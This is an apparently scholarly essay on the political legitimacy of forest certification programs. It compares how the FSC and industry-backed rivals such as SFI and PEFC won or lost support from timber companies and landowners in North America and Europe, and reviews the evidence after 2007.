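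It was unclear what Home Depot had promised. Lawson and Cashore describe a commitment to buy FSC-certified wood, but within two weeks a Vancouver business newspaper reported that forestry firms and environmentalists had interpreted the announcement differently. The difference mattered a great deal to the timber companies because, if "certified" could include SFI, they could keep Home Depot's business without joining the FSC, where they would hold a minority of the votes.

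The association reformed SFI in 2000 and handed its management to a new Sustainable Forestry Board, which included people from outside the industry. Companies, soon including Georgia-Pacific, International Paper, Louisiana-Pacific and Weyerhaeuser, began to use independent auditors. Fraser, another forest company, had all its land independently audited, including the first Canadian forests to be audited this way under SFI. The association and the American Tree Farm System, a program for smaller landowners, also agreed to recognise each other's certification.

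Lawson and Cashore report that these reforms gave SFI credibility with some conservation groups and leading retailers that had at first backed only the FSC. The FSC also made some of its principles easier for industry to accept. These changes didn't go far enough for Scientific Certification Systems, one of the FSC's original auditors, which launched its own program while continuing to offer FSC audits. The company's head of forest certification complained to the trade magazine TTJ about prescriptive standards and "bureaucratic hurdles". In the same TTJ report, an executive of International Paper, then the world's largest forest products company, said that his company and other major ones did not intend to adopt FSC certification. He called SFI the lifeblood of International Paper's own program and wanted everyone to stop fighting over brands.

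Within a few years, American forestry had two programs with outside audits and boards that represented several interests, but the biggest companies accepted only the industry's own. This is the alternation of convergence and divergence that Bernstein and Cashore describe in phase II. The programs came to be run in more similar ways, but the companies were almost as unwilling as before to let the FSC govern them.

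### One company, two decisions

JD Irving, a family-owned Canadian company with about 600,000 hectares of forest in Maine, joined the FSC. Auditors certified its Black Brook lands in New Brunswick in October 1998 and its Allagash lands in Maine in June 2000. The company later stopped supporting the FSC in Canada's Maritime provinces but continued to support it in the American Northeast. The forests on both sides of the border are similar and had been damaged by similar insect infestations, so the case is useful for examining what a company's support depends on.

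Irving had commercial reasons to join. Home Depot was a customer, and Irving wanted to lead a separate market for certified wood. But the two companies had been in contact since 1993, long before Home Depot's commitment, and Lawson and Cashore think Irving also wanted to distinguish itself as an environmental leader and answer critics of its logging.

They attribute the later split to each region's existing politics. In New Brunswick, opponents of pesticide spraying believed that the government and the forest companies had shut them out of decisions for decades. Small woodlot owners and the Mi'kmaq people had similar complaints. Many of these critics joined the FSC's regional standards process, where, unlike before, a large company could not bypass them. In Maine and its neighbours, environmental groups and timber companies had already spent years negotiating over land sales and clearcutting,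 and Seven Islands, which both sides respected, had a moderating influence. The northeastern process also settled its voting rules early, while the Maritime process relied on consensus and had few procedures for when consensus failed. Irving came to feel excluded from the Maritime process and left.

A company that leaves because it has no say is disputing the program's right to set rules, and cost alone would not explain that complaint. But the two regions also ended up with very different standards, so comparing them is not a clean test. Irving may have objected to the procedure or to the standards it produced, and a company that disliked the standards would have good reason to complain about the procedure instead.

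### What landowners said

Much of the timber came from people who had never heard of the labels that Home Depot and International Paper argued about. In Alabama, families and other private owners without mills held 70% of the private forest. For *Forest Certification in the Heart of Dixie*, Newsom, Cashore and colleagues sent questionnaires to 1,960 landowners in 14 randomly chosen counties in the autumn of 2000. They received 464 usable replies, a response rate of 25%. Only 22% of respondents had heard of forest certification before, so most were reacting to a definition they had just read.

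The questionnaire listed conditions, and owners marked which ones would have to hold before they would seriously consider certification. They could choose more than one.

| Condition | Share of owners who chose it |
|---|---|
| It is "the right thing to do" | 67% |
| It is free | 50% |
| The owner has a say in making the rules | 44% |
| Certified wood sells at a higher price | 33.6% |
| A landowner association recommends it | 12.4% |

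Owners ranked the moral condition well above the others. They saw wildlife habitat, timber productivity and environmental protection as the main benefits, and cared little about showing family and friends that they practised good forestry.

Two-thirds of Alabama's forest owners said that they would need to believe certification was right, so moral reasons would count in their decision. This doesn't mean that they morally approved of it, and exactly half of the respondents agreed that it was "just an additional layer of regulation". Some owners had more than one kind of reason. Since 67% and 50% add up to more than 100%, at least 17% must have wanted certification to be both right and free. The survey may overstate the importance of moral reasons, because it is easy to tick a box about doing the right thing.

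The 44% who wanted a say in the rules are more informative about political legitimacy, because their condition concerns who governs. Newsom and colleagues also asked owners whom they would trust to design and run a certification program. Owners most trusted landowner associations, professional foresters and the state government, and least trusted non-governmental organisations and auditors. Non-governmental organisations founded the FSC and auditors enforce its rules, so an owner could sincerely believe in responsible forestry and still reject the FSC as the body to define it.

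Owners in western Tennessee gave broadly similar answers. *Forest Certification and Nonindustrial Private Forest Landowners* (2007) found that more than eight in ten respondents there were willing to consider certification, for both practical and environmental reasons. They most trusted the state forestry division and consulting foresters. The survey covered only people with at least 40 acres, while the Alabama sample included owners of just one acre, so the two aren't directly comparable.

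### Did the rivals raise their requirements?

Researchers struggled to determine whether competition had made the two programs stricter, partly because they meant different things by "strict". *Differences that 'matter'?* compared a single indicator, the strip of forest that loggers must leave beside a stream, and found clear differences between the FSC and SFI and among the FSC's own regional standards. However, one rule is limited evidence of how strict a whole program is.

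Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott (2020), in *Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?*, separated three things that earlier studies had often mixed together. Scope is the range of issues that a program addresses. Prescriptiveness is how far it sets specific, compulsory requirements on those issues. Performance level is how demanding a requirement is. For example, a program that requires foresters to take care of streams includes streams in its scope. If it bans logging within 50 feet of the water, it becomes more prescriptive, and if it later widens the ban to 100 feet, it raises the performance level.

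They applied this to 48 social and environmental issues from a report for the US Green Building Council. They tracked the written standards of the FSC in the United States and SFI from 2008 to 2016. By then the two programs covered about a third of the country's commercially harvested timberland, including most of the land that corporations owned.

The scope of the two programs hardly changed. They addressed much the same issues throughout, and both added carbon emissions in 2010. Prescriptiveness rose in both, but more in the FSC, so the gap between them widened. Judge-Lord and colleagues call this pattern "upwardly divergent". A researcher would miss the widening gap by looking only at scope, which was similar in both programs, or only at the direction of change, which would suggest a race to the top.

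They could not add performance levels up into a score, because most of them differ in kind. A few examples give the flavour:

| Issue | FSC in the United States | SFI |
|---|---|---|
| Converting forest to other uses | Prohibits it, except in limited areas with clear long-term conservation benefits | Has no specific policy |
| Old-growth forest | Normally requires conservation, and allows only restoration work on public land | Asks members to support conservation programs |
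| Indigenous peoples | Requires free, prior and informed consent | Requires a written policy that recognises their rights |
| Public reporting | Requires it on public and private land | Requires it on public land |

The requirements that the FSC added were also more likely to impose costs on companies, while many of those that SFI added might even have benefited them. For example, a rule that makes companies train their loggers could improve the whole industry's reputation and workforce, and each company would be more willing to pay for the training if its competitors had to pay too.

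The study compares what the standards require on paper and doesn't cover how strictly auditors apply them. It begins eight years after SFI's main reforms of 2000, so it can't show whether those reforms made SFI's forest rules stricter at the time.

### Imitation or a changed view of what is proper

SFI's reforms came in the year after Home Depot's announcement, which favours the simpler explanation that the industry copied the FSC's most visible features to keep its customers. Boise Cascade, a timber company, was promoting third-party audits of its forests while the Rainforest Action Network was campaigning against it. Meidinger notes that corporate officials often told interviewers they had "no real choice" about environmental certification. The officials gave reasons such as bad publicity, buyers' demands and the threat of regulation, so they had weighed their options and found only one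 workable. Their support was therefore not the taken-for-granted kind that Suchman calls cognitive, although "no real choice" sounds like it.

Later evidence supports the same conclusion. A program that copies to gain an advantage should choose changes that buyers can see and that cost its members little. Judge-Lord and colleagues say their results are consistent with the hypothesis that industry-backed programs favour the less costly kinds of strictness.

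Still, the new board is harder to explain as a change made only for appearances, because a company can budget for an auditor but cannot know in advance what outsiders on a board will decide. The association might have given up some control because retailers and conservation groups would accept nothing less. In that case, any change in norms could have happened among the retailers or their critics, with the timber companies responding only to commercial pressure.

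The companies could also have sincerely come to believe that a respectable program needs outside auditors while still believing that the FSC had no right to regulate their forests. SFI's reforms are some evidence that they came to value outside auditing, but no evidence that they accepted the FSC's authority, since SFI's purpose was to make that unnecessary.

Even some businesses that use the FSC label treat their support as open to review. PRINTING United Alliance's *Is It Time to Reconsider FSC Forest Certification for Paper Products?* (2025) raises doubts about the FSC's expanded labour, safety and fraud-detection requirements, given that the United States and Canada already have strong labour and safety laws. The objection is partly about whether the rules are appropriate, as well as about cost. But an American printer who reconsiders the label each time the rules change is still making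 its own decision rather than deferring to the FSC.

Better evidence about SFI would have to come from cases where companies acting from self-interest would behave differently from companies acting from conviction. One could compare companies that sold to Home Depot with companies whose customers never asked about certification. If both groups adopted outside audits at the same time, customer pressure would be a weaker explanation, though the second group might have feared that its customers would ask next. The association's internal papers from 1999 and 2000 would also help, especially if members defended the reforms in private with reasons they had no need to invent. Decisions by the Sustainable Forestry Board would be more revealing still, especially if its outside members ever outvoted the industry on an expensive rule that no shopper would notice, and the companies obeyed when they could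 easily have left.

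## Forest owners in British Columbia, Germany, Sweden, the United Kingdom and Finland

Most large American timber companies refused the FSC, but large companies in some other countries accepted it. To find out why, Cashore, Auld and Newsom compared the United States with British Columbia, Germany, the United Kingdom and Sweden in *Governing through markets*. The FSC had the same international principles and voting chambers everywhere, so differences in support should come from local conditions.

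The detailed requirements differ by region, though, so local politics affects both the owners' response and the standard they respond to.

### Four local conditions and three strategies

The same three political scientists had already compared eight regions in a 2003 article, *Forest certification (eco-labeling) programs and their policy-making authority*, and drawn seven hypotheses from the differences. Four conditions make up most of the explanation.

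*Dependence on foreign buyers* makes a forest sector easier to pressure. A logging company may have influence with its own government, but not with a British hardware chain that faces protesters. An owner who sells logs to the nearest sawmill may never meet a customer who asks for a certification label.

*Concentration and ownership* matter because a few big companies are easier to target than many small owners. Campaigners can name a big company publicly, its decision to join covers a large area of forest, and the audit costs little per hectare. Families with small woodlots are unknown to shoppers, pay more per hectare, and have to be persuaded one at a time.

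*Unity of the sector's associations* usually works against the FSC. A united association can stop members from joining the FSC on their own and pay for a rival program. If the associations are weak or divided, one company can join and pressure the others to follow.

*Public discontent with forest policy* gives companies a reason to want an outside endorsement, since few people believe the companies' own assurances. Where the public is content, owners see no need for the label. But discontent can hurt the FSC later, because it brings angry critics into the regional talks. Lawson and Cashore found this in the Canadian Maritimes, where JD Irving eventually left the FSC.

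A program's supporters can respond to these conditions in three ways. They can try to change how firms evaluate the program, which Cashore and his co-authors call converting. A boycott can produce pragmatic support, while convincing a forester that old trees ought to stay standing would produce moral support. Supporters can also conform, which means changing the program to suit the firms, for instance by relaxing a rule that small owners can't afford to follow. The easiest strategy is to inform firms that already agree with the program's aims that it exists, but this can't win over anyone else. An exporter with worried customers is a good candidate for converting, while a united association of small owners who sell at home can wait for the program to conform.

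### British Columbia

The provincial government owns most of British Columbia's forest and licenses companies to log it. Canada's pulp and paper association had paid to develop a different program, run by the Canadian Standards Association. *Forest Certification* (Elliott 2000) reports that no company had registered under it by June 1998, almost two years after the standard was ready. The program required long public consultations, paper prices had fallen, and buyers' groups in Europe criticized the program.

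Greenpeace meanwhile lobbied the companies' customers abroad. In November 1997 the British retailer B&Q announced it was cancelling an order worth between US$1 million and US$2 million from MacMillan Bloedel, the province's largest forest company. Campaigners estimated that the industry had lost more than $10 million in business by the following May. In June 1998 MacMillan Bloedel, International Forest Products (Interfor) and Western Forest Products all said they planned to reduce or end clearcutting in old-growth forests. Western also had an FSC-accredited auditor do a preliminary assessment. A Greenpeace activist quoted in BuildingGreen's *Major Breakthrough on Forest Certification in British Columbia* (1998) said the three companies controlled more than half of the province's coastal forests, so campaigners had needed to persuade only a few company boards.

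Western applied for FSC certification for pragmatic reasons. Its chief forester, Bill Dumont, told The Christian Science Monitor (*Consumers Nudge Timber Firms to Prove They're Worthy*) that certification "is a marketing issue" and that Greenpeace had "hammered" the company's customers. Pulp & Paper Canada described the application as a gamble that FSC approval would protect Western from European boycotts.

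MacMillan Bloedel's president, Tom Stephens, gave a broader set of reasons. Paquet's *The Changing Face of Forestry* quotes him citing customers' wish for certified products, but also "changing social values" and new knowledge of forest ecology. He may have been sincere about values, but the company was working towards certification by the FSC, the Canadian Standards Association and the International Organization for Standardization at the same time. This was a sensible way to satisfy every customer, but it would be odd if the company believed that one of the three had the right to govern it.

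The case also shows that the effect of depending on foreign buyers varies with who those buyers are. Canada sold most of its exported lumber to the United States, where Elliott found little demand for certification. The United Kingdom was British Columbia's largest European market, but a Canadian House of Commons report valued its purchases at only about 230 million dollars a year. A fairly small market can therefore have a large effect if its retailers are exposed to campaigns.

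Support didn't grow steadily afterwards. A policy brief for the Scholars Strategy Network names leading British Columbia companies among those that withdrew their support, and blames environmental groups for toughening the standard on firms that the government already regulated strictly. Western, Interfor and the public agency BC Timber Sales later obtained FSC certificates for about 850,000 hectares in the Great Bear Rainforest. The announcement, *Group of Companies Receive International Eco-certification in the Great Bear*, presented this as a response to growing market demand.

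### Germany

German buyers put pressure on forestry in other countries. By 1995, according to Elliott, leading German publishers had signed a letter that criticised clearcutting and said they would ask their suppliers to improve. The letter was a serious matter for Swedish paper companies, but German families who sold logs to local sawmills had little to fear from it.

German forest owners played a large part in developing PEFC, the umbrella body for national programs. Its German branch started in 1999, and PEFC endorsed it on 27 July 2000. The branch's two stated aims are better forest management and "a marketing tool for wooden products", the second of which is plainly pragmatic. PEFC's share of German forest climbed quickly until 2003 and then stayed a little under 70% for years. By 2024 it had reached 79.3%, against 10.9% for the FSC, according to the *Indicator* on sustainable forestry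 from the Umweltbundesamt, Germany's federal environment agency.

The agency attributes the late rise mainly to a federal coronavirus stimulus payment to forest owners that required certification. An owner who certifies to collect a government payment is acting on a logic of consequences. Buyers in the supply chain, who are supposed to give an NSMD program its authority, played little part in the rise.

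The FSC did better with public owners. According to a list from FSC Deutschland (2026), the city of Freiburg has held a certificate for its forest since August 1999, and Baden-Württemberg's state forest, of more than 313,000 hectares, has been certified since 2014. A city council doesn't depend on timber sales as a sawmill does, so it can more easily choose the stricter label because its members think that is right. Moral support in Germany therefore seems most likely to come from public owners, but they can also withdraw it. Hesse's government, whatever its reasons, still treated membership as an open question and took its state forest of more than 340,000 hectares out of the FSC. The Umweltbundesamt gives this as the main reason the program's share fell by almost four percentage points in 2024.

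### Sweden

In the early 1990s, Sweden's large forest companies began looking for a way to describe their forestry that environmental groups would vouch for. Greenpeace had already campaigned against them over chlorine bleaching. Swedish forest law at the time put timber production first, so a company gained little credit by obeying it. The companies also believed they had improved a good deal since the 1970s and wanted customers to know. Elliott used interviews and the minutes of 21 meetings to reconstruct what happened next. He worked for the environmental group WWF, which helped start the Swedish process, so he may have been more sympathetic to the FSC's side.

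By 1993 three companies, AssiDomän, Stora and Korsnäs, favoured certification, while MoDo and SCA were reluctant. Elliott could not explain the split by the companies' export markets, the location of their forests or how much of their own wood they grew. It was also unclear whether the reluctant companies had worse environmental records. But he found that the three leaders were the only Swedish suppliers of drink carton board to Tetra Pak. Tetra Pak was under pressure from consumers about its packaging and had suggested that independently checked information about the forests would help.

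Elliott's other explanation is corporate culture, since AssiDomän and Stora both wanted to be known as green companies. Korsnäs sold to Tetra Pak and also supported certification, but Elliott doesn't describe a green culture there. That favours the customer over culture as the explanation, though one company is weak evidence.

In May 1995, WWF and the Swedish Society for Nature Conservation published criteria that would protect at least 5% of each forest holding. On the same day, the industry and the forest owners announced their own Nordic certification project. They stayed united until January 1996, when AssiDomän and Korsnäs said they were ready to join the FSC's Swedish working group without the others. The other companies then joined, and the forest owners followed in February.

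The working group had six environmental, six economic and three social representatives, and its decisions had to be unanimous. Some campaigners were surprised that the companies didn't systematically oppose them. The companies asked for scientific evidence behind each rule, and the environmental groups gradually agreed that where evidence was missing, the standard should call for more research. Ecologists from the companies and biologists from the campaign groups already respected one another, and some had worked together on field trials. The working group was close to the kind of forum Bernstein and Cashore think a program needs before it can reach phase III.

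Certification did not win over Sweden's small forest owners. About 336,000 private owners hold 51% of the country's productive forest, in holdings that average 47 hectares (Keskitalo, Sandström and colleagues, 2009, *Local Consequences of Applying International Norms*). Owners in the north were in conflict with the indigenous Sami over reindeer grazing. The southern owners' association, Södra, did not face this conflict, but it feared that the rules would cut harvests by more than 10%, on top of the 3% to 4% its members already lost because of the law. The regional associations withdrew together in spring 1997. Elliott thinks their leaders wrongly assumed that certification could not go ahead without them.

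The remaining members agreed on a standard that June, although Greenpeace could not support it because it allowed some exotic trees and fertiliser. In January 1998 it became the first national standard the FSC approved. By then AssiDomän, Korsnäs and Stora had certified 2.7 million hectares. The small owners later set up a Swedish PEFC program.

Keskitalo and colleagues interviewed people in northern Sweden between 2003 and 2005, several years after the companies had joined. Forestry representatives described certification as a de facto requirement. They tended to accept the conservation the FSC demanded as a fact of the market, while complaining about the additional land the state put into reserves. This resembles cognitive legitimacy, but they took for granted the customers' power rather than the FSC's right to make rules. Some objected that the FSC set no upper limit on how much forest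 an owner might have to leave alone.

The large companies stayed with the FSC after the less demanding PEFC label became available, but they also had to satisfy customers such as IKEA, which had sat on the working group, and avoid pressure from campaigners.

### The United Kingdom

British retailers had committed early to certified wood, mainly with imports in mind. But British growers sold to some of the same retailers, which could now reject uncertified Scottish timber in favour of certified Swedish timber. So growers faced pressure at home similar to what exporters faced abroad.

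Forest owners in the United Kingdom did not have to choose between the FSC and a rival. In 1997 the Forestry Commission, the government's forestry body, began bringing growers, businesses and campaigners together to work out how auditors might assess a forest. In 1998 the participants agreed to own the standard themselves and decide everything by consensus, according to the history published by the UK Woodland Assurance Scheme (UKWAS), which they launched in 1999.

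Despite its name, the UK Woodland Assurance Scheme is a standard and does not issue a label. Certification programs use it, and Goodall, a Forestry Commission official, stressed in *Update on the UK Woodland Assurance Scheme* that it doesn't "recognise" them. An auditor checks a British forest against the standard, and the owner can then receive the FSC's label. TTJ reports that PEFC adopted the same standard for its British certificates in 2002.

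This is a clear case of a program conforming. The FSC kept its principles but accepted detailed requirements that British growers helped to write, in talks that a government body convened. An owner could follow the requirements without deciding whether the FSC had the right to impose them. The arrangement depended on the state more than the FSC's ban on government members would suggest. The Commission certified all 800,000 hectares it managed in 1999, according to a minister's statement to Parliament (Hansard, 2003). Private owners were slower, and 24% of private woodland is certified, according to UKWAS.

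The reasons for using the labels seem mostly commercial. Public forests in Wales have had FSC certificates since November 1999 and added PEFC in February 2010. Natural Resources Wales says in *Our forest and woodland certification* that being able to supply timber under either label gives growers and customers flexibility. An owner that offers both labels has not judged which program deserves to govern. But the agreement to decide by consensus suggests that the participants had come to see the shared standard as a proper place to settle arguments. Anything like political legitimacy in British forestry may therefore belong more to UKWAS than to either label.

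### Finland and the revised theory

Finland exports a lot of paper, and its customers included the German publishers who had complained about clearcutting. Under the original theory, it should have followed Sweden. It did not, and Cashore returned to the theory with Auld, Newsom and a new co-author, Elizabeth Egan.

Finland began similarly. In August 1996, 29 groups, including environmental ones, met to write a national standard that they hoped the FSC would adopt. The environmental groups left in 1997. *Certifying Extinction?*, a Greenpeace report (Harkki 2004), says that most of the other members had shown no real commitment to ecologically sound forestry. Forest owners and industry finished the standard themselves. Certification began in 1999, and within a year the program covered 95% of the country's forests. PEFC endorsed it in May 2000.

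The 95% figure is poor evidence of acceptance. Thirteen regional forestry centres applied for the certificates, and owners who belonged to a local forest management association were included automatically unless they opted out in writing. Harkki reports that some owners did not know their forests were certified. When Keskitalo and colleagues interviewed 18 people in northern Finland, none brought up certification as an important influence on how they used the forest. When asked about it, they mostly called it a natural step forward with little local effect.

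Ownership explains part of the outcome. Small private owners hold more than half of Finland's forest, and companies hold only 8%, compared with 25% in Sweden. In *Competing for Legitimacy*, Mars (2005) concludes that the small owners' associations were immensely influential. He expects owners and industry to keep the cheaper and less intrusive program until consumers show significant demand for the FSC. But small owners also hold about half of Sweden's forest, so ownership can't explain everything.

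Cashore, Egan and colleagues (2007), in *Revising Theories of Nonstate Market-Driven (NSMD) Governance*, make two changes to the theory. First, they consider how much foreign buyers depend on the exporter, whereas the earlier version looked mainly at how much the exporter depended on them. Finnish mills, for example, made printing paper that customers could not easily replace, which gave the Finnish sector more room to resist.

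Suppose campaigners' protests can cost a publisher $6 for each tonne of paper it buys without the FSC label. If changing suppliers costs $2 a tonne, the publisher will change, so the supplier has good reason to join the FSC. If changing costs $10 a tonne, the publisher will put up with the protests, and the supplier can ignore the publisher's threats to leave. The supplier may export the same share of its paper in both cases.

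The second change concerns whether campaigners promote the FSC in a country to change that country's own forestry or mainly to help improve forests elsewhere. Cashore and colleagues found that this seems to affect how receptive the whole forest sector is. A sector can more easily accept a label aimed at forestry in other countries, which fits the difference between Britain and Finland. British retailers were largely concerned with imported wood, while environmental groups in Finland wanted Finnish owners to log differently.

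Some Finns also rejected the FSC on principle. Hannes Mäntyranta, a communications coordinator at the Finnish Forest Association, wrote a history of the dispute. De Man (2003), reviewing the book in *Hannes Mäntyranta, Forest Certification*, thinks it expresses a view most Finnish forest people probably shared, that environmentalists had no right to interfere as they did. He recalls a 2002 newspaper cartoon in which the Rovaniemi airport fire brigade goes on red alert because a planeload of Germans is landing to protect Lapland's forests. De Man, who had worked for both paper companies and environmental groups, thought the dispute was as much about autonomy and national pride as about forestry standards.

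This is a judgement about who may govern, so it bears directly on political legitimacy. It also suited the owners, because the national program cost them less.

### What a handful of cases can establish

The comparison gives good reason to think that local conditions affect whether owners support the FSC, but it is less useful for showing which conditions matter most. If each of the four conditions is either present or absent, there are 16 possible combinations, and five places can show at most five of them. The two conditions added after the Finland study raise the number of combinations to 64, while Finland brings the number of places to only six. The researchers also developed their hypotheses from the same cases that the hypotheses are meant to explain. Finland was a fairer test because it was not one of those cases, but the theory had to be revised to account for it.

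The places also influenced one another. British buyers put pressure on British Columbia and Sweden. In April 1997 the Finnish working group published a standard that Swedish forest owners considered weaker than their own draft. According to Elliott, this helped persuade the Swedish owners to leave the FSC talks. A researcher who treats Sweden and Finland as separate results therefore counts some of the same events twice.

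Comparing companies within one country avoids some of these problems. Swedish companies shared a government, a public and an industry association, so none of those can explain why AssiDomän moved before SCA. The comparison points to a large customer, which is a pragmatic reason.

These cases don't test very well whether self-interest turned into moral acceptance. The four conditions mostly explain how much pressure owners felt and how well they could resist it. The strongest sign of changed thinking comes from the Swedish working group, where companies and campaigners changed their positions in response to evidence, but mainly on particular forestry practices.

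It would be more telling if the big Swedish companies stayed with the FSC even after Tetra Pak and IKEA accepted PEFC on equal terms and campaigners stopped objecting to it, because the companies could then leave at almost no commercial risk.

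## Forest certification since 2007: whether any program reached the third phase

When Bernstein and Cashore published their model in 2007, the FSC had certified roughly 90 million hectares of forest and PEFC roughly 200 million. The FSC's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives 171.4 million hectares, 7.4% more than a year earlier, and PEFC (2026) counts 296 million at the end of 2025. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO, 2025) estimates that the world has 4.14 billion hectares of forest, of which 2.13 billion are under a long-term management plan, the closest available measure of managed forest.

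| Certified by | Million hectares | Share of forest with a management plan | Share of all forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSC | 171 | 8% | 4% |
| PEFC | 296 | 14% | 7% |
| Both | 62 to 95 | 3% to 4% | 1.5% to 2.3% |
| Either | 372 to 405 | 17% to 19% | 9% to 10% |

The area certified by both programs is uncertain. PEFC (2021) reported a joint estimate of about 95 million hectares for mid-2020. Textile Exchange, a non-profit that tracks materials for the clothing industry, puts the area at about 1.5% of all forest in 2024, or about 62 million hectares. Both programs excluded Russian and Belarusian timber after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, which probably explains much of the difference.

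Certification has grown from about 7% of the world's forest in 2007 to 9% or 10% now, but not steadily. PEFC (2018) counted 431 million hectares certified by FSC, PEFC or both in mid-2017, more than today. In phase III, virtually every legitimate firm in the sector belongs to the program. Even if we count only the 1.2 billion hectares that FAO lists as managed mainly for production, the two labels together cover about a third of that area.

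Most certified forest is also outside the tropics, where deforestation led campaigners to start the FSC. Nearly half of the world's forest is tropical, but only about 8% of FSC-certified forest is (13.5 million hectares). North America and Europe have 82% of PEFC-certified forest.

### How PEFC recognises national programs

PEFC grew large by endorsing programs that already existed. A national body writes its own forest standard and applies for recognition. PEFC then appoints an independent assessor and publishes the documents for 60 days of public comment, according to PEFC's *International Endorsement*. The assessor compares the national rules with PEFC's international benchmarks. If the program passes, PEFC's general assembly votes on whether to endorse it, which requires a two-thirds majority. Timber certified under an endorsed program can carry the PEFC label worldwide. The national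 body must begin a review of its standard within five years or risk suspension.

SFI, the American industry's program, joined in this way and now supplies about half of PEFC's certified area, most of it in Canada.

According to PEFC, each national member has between one and seven votes in the assembly, depending on the fees it pays, and each international stakeholder member has one. The stakeholder members are mostly timber and paper companies and their trade associations, though the few exceptions include an international union federation and a community forestry organisation. In its annual review, PEFC (2026) says it is "particularly encouraging environmental and social NGOs" to join.

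Bernstein and Cashore allowed that phase III might be a network of programs with shared norms. PEFC is such a network, and it covers a larger area than FSC. But in the model, phase III brings opponents into one political community, and the big environmental campaign groups have mostly stayed out of PEFC. Forest owners who accept rules that their own associations helped write have also not had to accept anyone else's authority.

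### Owners with two labels

A firm that regards the FSC as the proper authority should stay with it when a cheaper label becomes available. PEFC's label is usually less demanding and is available in most countries where the FSC has certified a lot of forest, so owners have had plenty of opportunity to switch.

Many forest owners hold both FSC and PEFC certificates. According to Textile Exchange, nearly two-fifths of FSC-certified forest is also PEFC-certified. These owners could drop the FSC, save the cost of an audit and still sell certified wood. They evidently think the FSC label is worth paying for, though probably because some of their customers insist on it. When the 2017 figures on double certification came out, PEFC's head named market access as one cause. Stora Enso, whose Swedish predecessor helped bring the FSC to Sweden, is now a stakeholder member of PEFC.

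The Woodland Trust, a British conservation charity that owns a lot of woodland, is a more likely example of moral support. It has held an FSC certificate for more than 25 years, and it has less reason than a timber company to care what a sawmill's customers want. But both labels use the same forest standard in the United Kingdom, so switching would not free the Trust from any forest rules, and its loyalty has never been tested much.

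### Suspensions, expulsions and remedy

Perum Perhutani, Indonesia's state forestry company on Java, was one of the earliest certified companies. The Rainforest Alliance certified its teak plantations in 1990. By 2001 the company's armed guards were in violent conflict with villagers, and the Alliance suspended the certificates. Bartley recounts in *Rules without Rights* that the company eventually disarmed its guards and introduced a new production-sharing scheme. Several of its forests then regained their certificates.

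Perhutani gave up something substantial to comply, as we would expect of a firm that accepts a program's authority. But it supplied furniture makers, and the label helped them sell to Europe and North America. It also complied slowly, and during the long attempts at recertification, auditors had to deal with the killing of another villager.

The FSC can also cut all ties with a corporate group for destructive conduct anywhere in its business, including in forests that never carried the label. It did this to the Indonesian paper company Asia Pulp & Paper (APP) in 2007, to its rival APRIL in 2013, and to the Austrian timber company Schweighofer (now HS Timber) in 2017. At the end of 2025, all three groups were on PEFC's list of stakeholder members. Companies the FSC had expelled could therefore vote in the rival program, which must weaken the penalty.

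We can learn little from an expulsion about whether a company accepts the FSC's right to judge it, because the company has no choice. Its decision whether to seek readmission is a better test. Under the FSC's Remedy Framework, a company that wants to return must repair past social and environmental harm and have the repairs verified. APRIL agreed to enter this process in 2023, even though restoring forest and compensating communities is expensive and it could have kept only its PEFC certification.

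The expense would be good evidence of moral acceptance if it exceeded what the company could gain from renewed access to customers who buy only FSC paper. Outsiders can't easily make that comparison. The work is also at an early stage, and the FSC was still developing tools for the framework in 2025. That June it held a forum on remedy in Jakarta, where communities affected by deforestation urged it to go faster and do more.

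### Campaigners who left

The FSC's tenth General Assembly met in Panama City in October 2025. Members had debated 49 motions over the preceding months, of which 36 reached a vote and 16 passed. The sponsors of the 20 that were voted down will have to decide whether to try again or give up on the organisation. The FSC has more than 1,200 members, including 132 who joined in 2025, 50% more than joined in 2024. People who spend months drafting motions presumably think the assembly is worth persuading. This is the strongest sign of phase III in forestry, though it applies only to those who have stayed.

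Several important campaign groups have left the FSC. The Swedish Society for Nature Conservation, which had helped WWF write the first Swedish criteria, left the FSC's Swedish branch in 2010. FERN, a European forest campaign group, gave up its membership in 2011. Greenpeace International, a founding member, did not renew its membership in 2018, saying it no longer trusted the FSC to protect forests consistently, especially in countries with weak government.

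Greenpeace had won an important argument within the FSC before it left. In 2014, FSC members passed a motion that Greenpeace had championed to protect intact forest landscapes, which are large areas that people have hardly disturbed. The motion proved very hard to put into practice. The FSC later ran pilot projects in Brazil, Canada, Peru and the Republic of Congo, and in 2025 its secretariat proposed yet another approach because the existing one took too much work to repeat across whole countries. Phase III requires groups to stay committed to the program, which is difficult when they win a vote and then wait years for the result.

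Sandra Moog, André Spicer and Steffen Böhm made the most thorough case that such departures follow from the way the FSC works. In *The Politics of Multi-Stakeholder Initiatives* (2015), they traced its first two decades and concluded that it had got companies and campaigners to agree on forestry standards but had not transformed commercial forestry or stopped tropical deforestation. They blamed market forces and the difference in resources between companies and campaign groups. An equal share of the votes doesn't give a small charity the staff to follow every committee. Campaign groups then have to choose between lending their reputation to results they dislike and leaving, which gives up their influence and makes the program less legitimate.

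Bernstein and Cashore expected repeated contact to draw opponents together, provided that weaker participants had a fair chance to affect the outcome. Moog and her co-authors describe what happens when weaker participants lack that chance. Their account therefore does more to explain why the FSC might stay stuck in phase II than to refute the model.

In its reply on deforestation, the FSC cites a study by Inoussa Boubacar and Yaya Sissoko, who compared 70 countries from 2000 to 2021 and found that certification helped maintain or increase forest cover, most strongly in lower-middle-income countries. The finding is relevant, but forest cover can rise because of new plantations even as old forest disappears. Countries that certify more may also govern their forests better in other ways. Because FSC certificates cover less than 1% of the world's tropical forest, certification can have had only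 a small direct effect on the global total.

The FSC responds to criticism that it has lost legitimacy by pointing to its growing membership and to its assembly, which its chair describes as a platform where people from different realities reach a common understanding. It has also stepped up investigations of false claims in risky supply chains. In 2025 its members voted to evaluate, but not yet adopt, a digital system for tracking volumes of certified wood. A stricter system would answer critics who doubt the label, but it would cost certificate holders money.

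### Certification under two governments

Bartley did fieldwork on forests and factories in Indonesia and China because the same private rules applied under very different governments. He wanted to explain why so few Indonesian forests were certified after Perhutani's early start, while FSC certification grew quickly, "albeit shakily", in China.

Bartley's explanation is that high standards may be easier to implement "in more repressive environments", where people are less able to object. After Indonesia turned to democracy, villagers and activists could contest a company's claim to land, and auditors who asked about land rights found disputes they could not ignore. In China, the state controlled land more firmly and allowed less protest, so auditors met fewer open disputes.

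More generally, he argues that private rules for land and labour have mostly failed to produce meaningful sustainability or fairness. He thinks the rules were more than cosmetic but did not reliably lead to improvement. He criticises the "hope of transcendence", his term for the belief that buyers' demands can free a forest or factory from its local politics and bring it up to global best practice.

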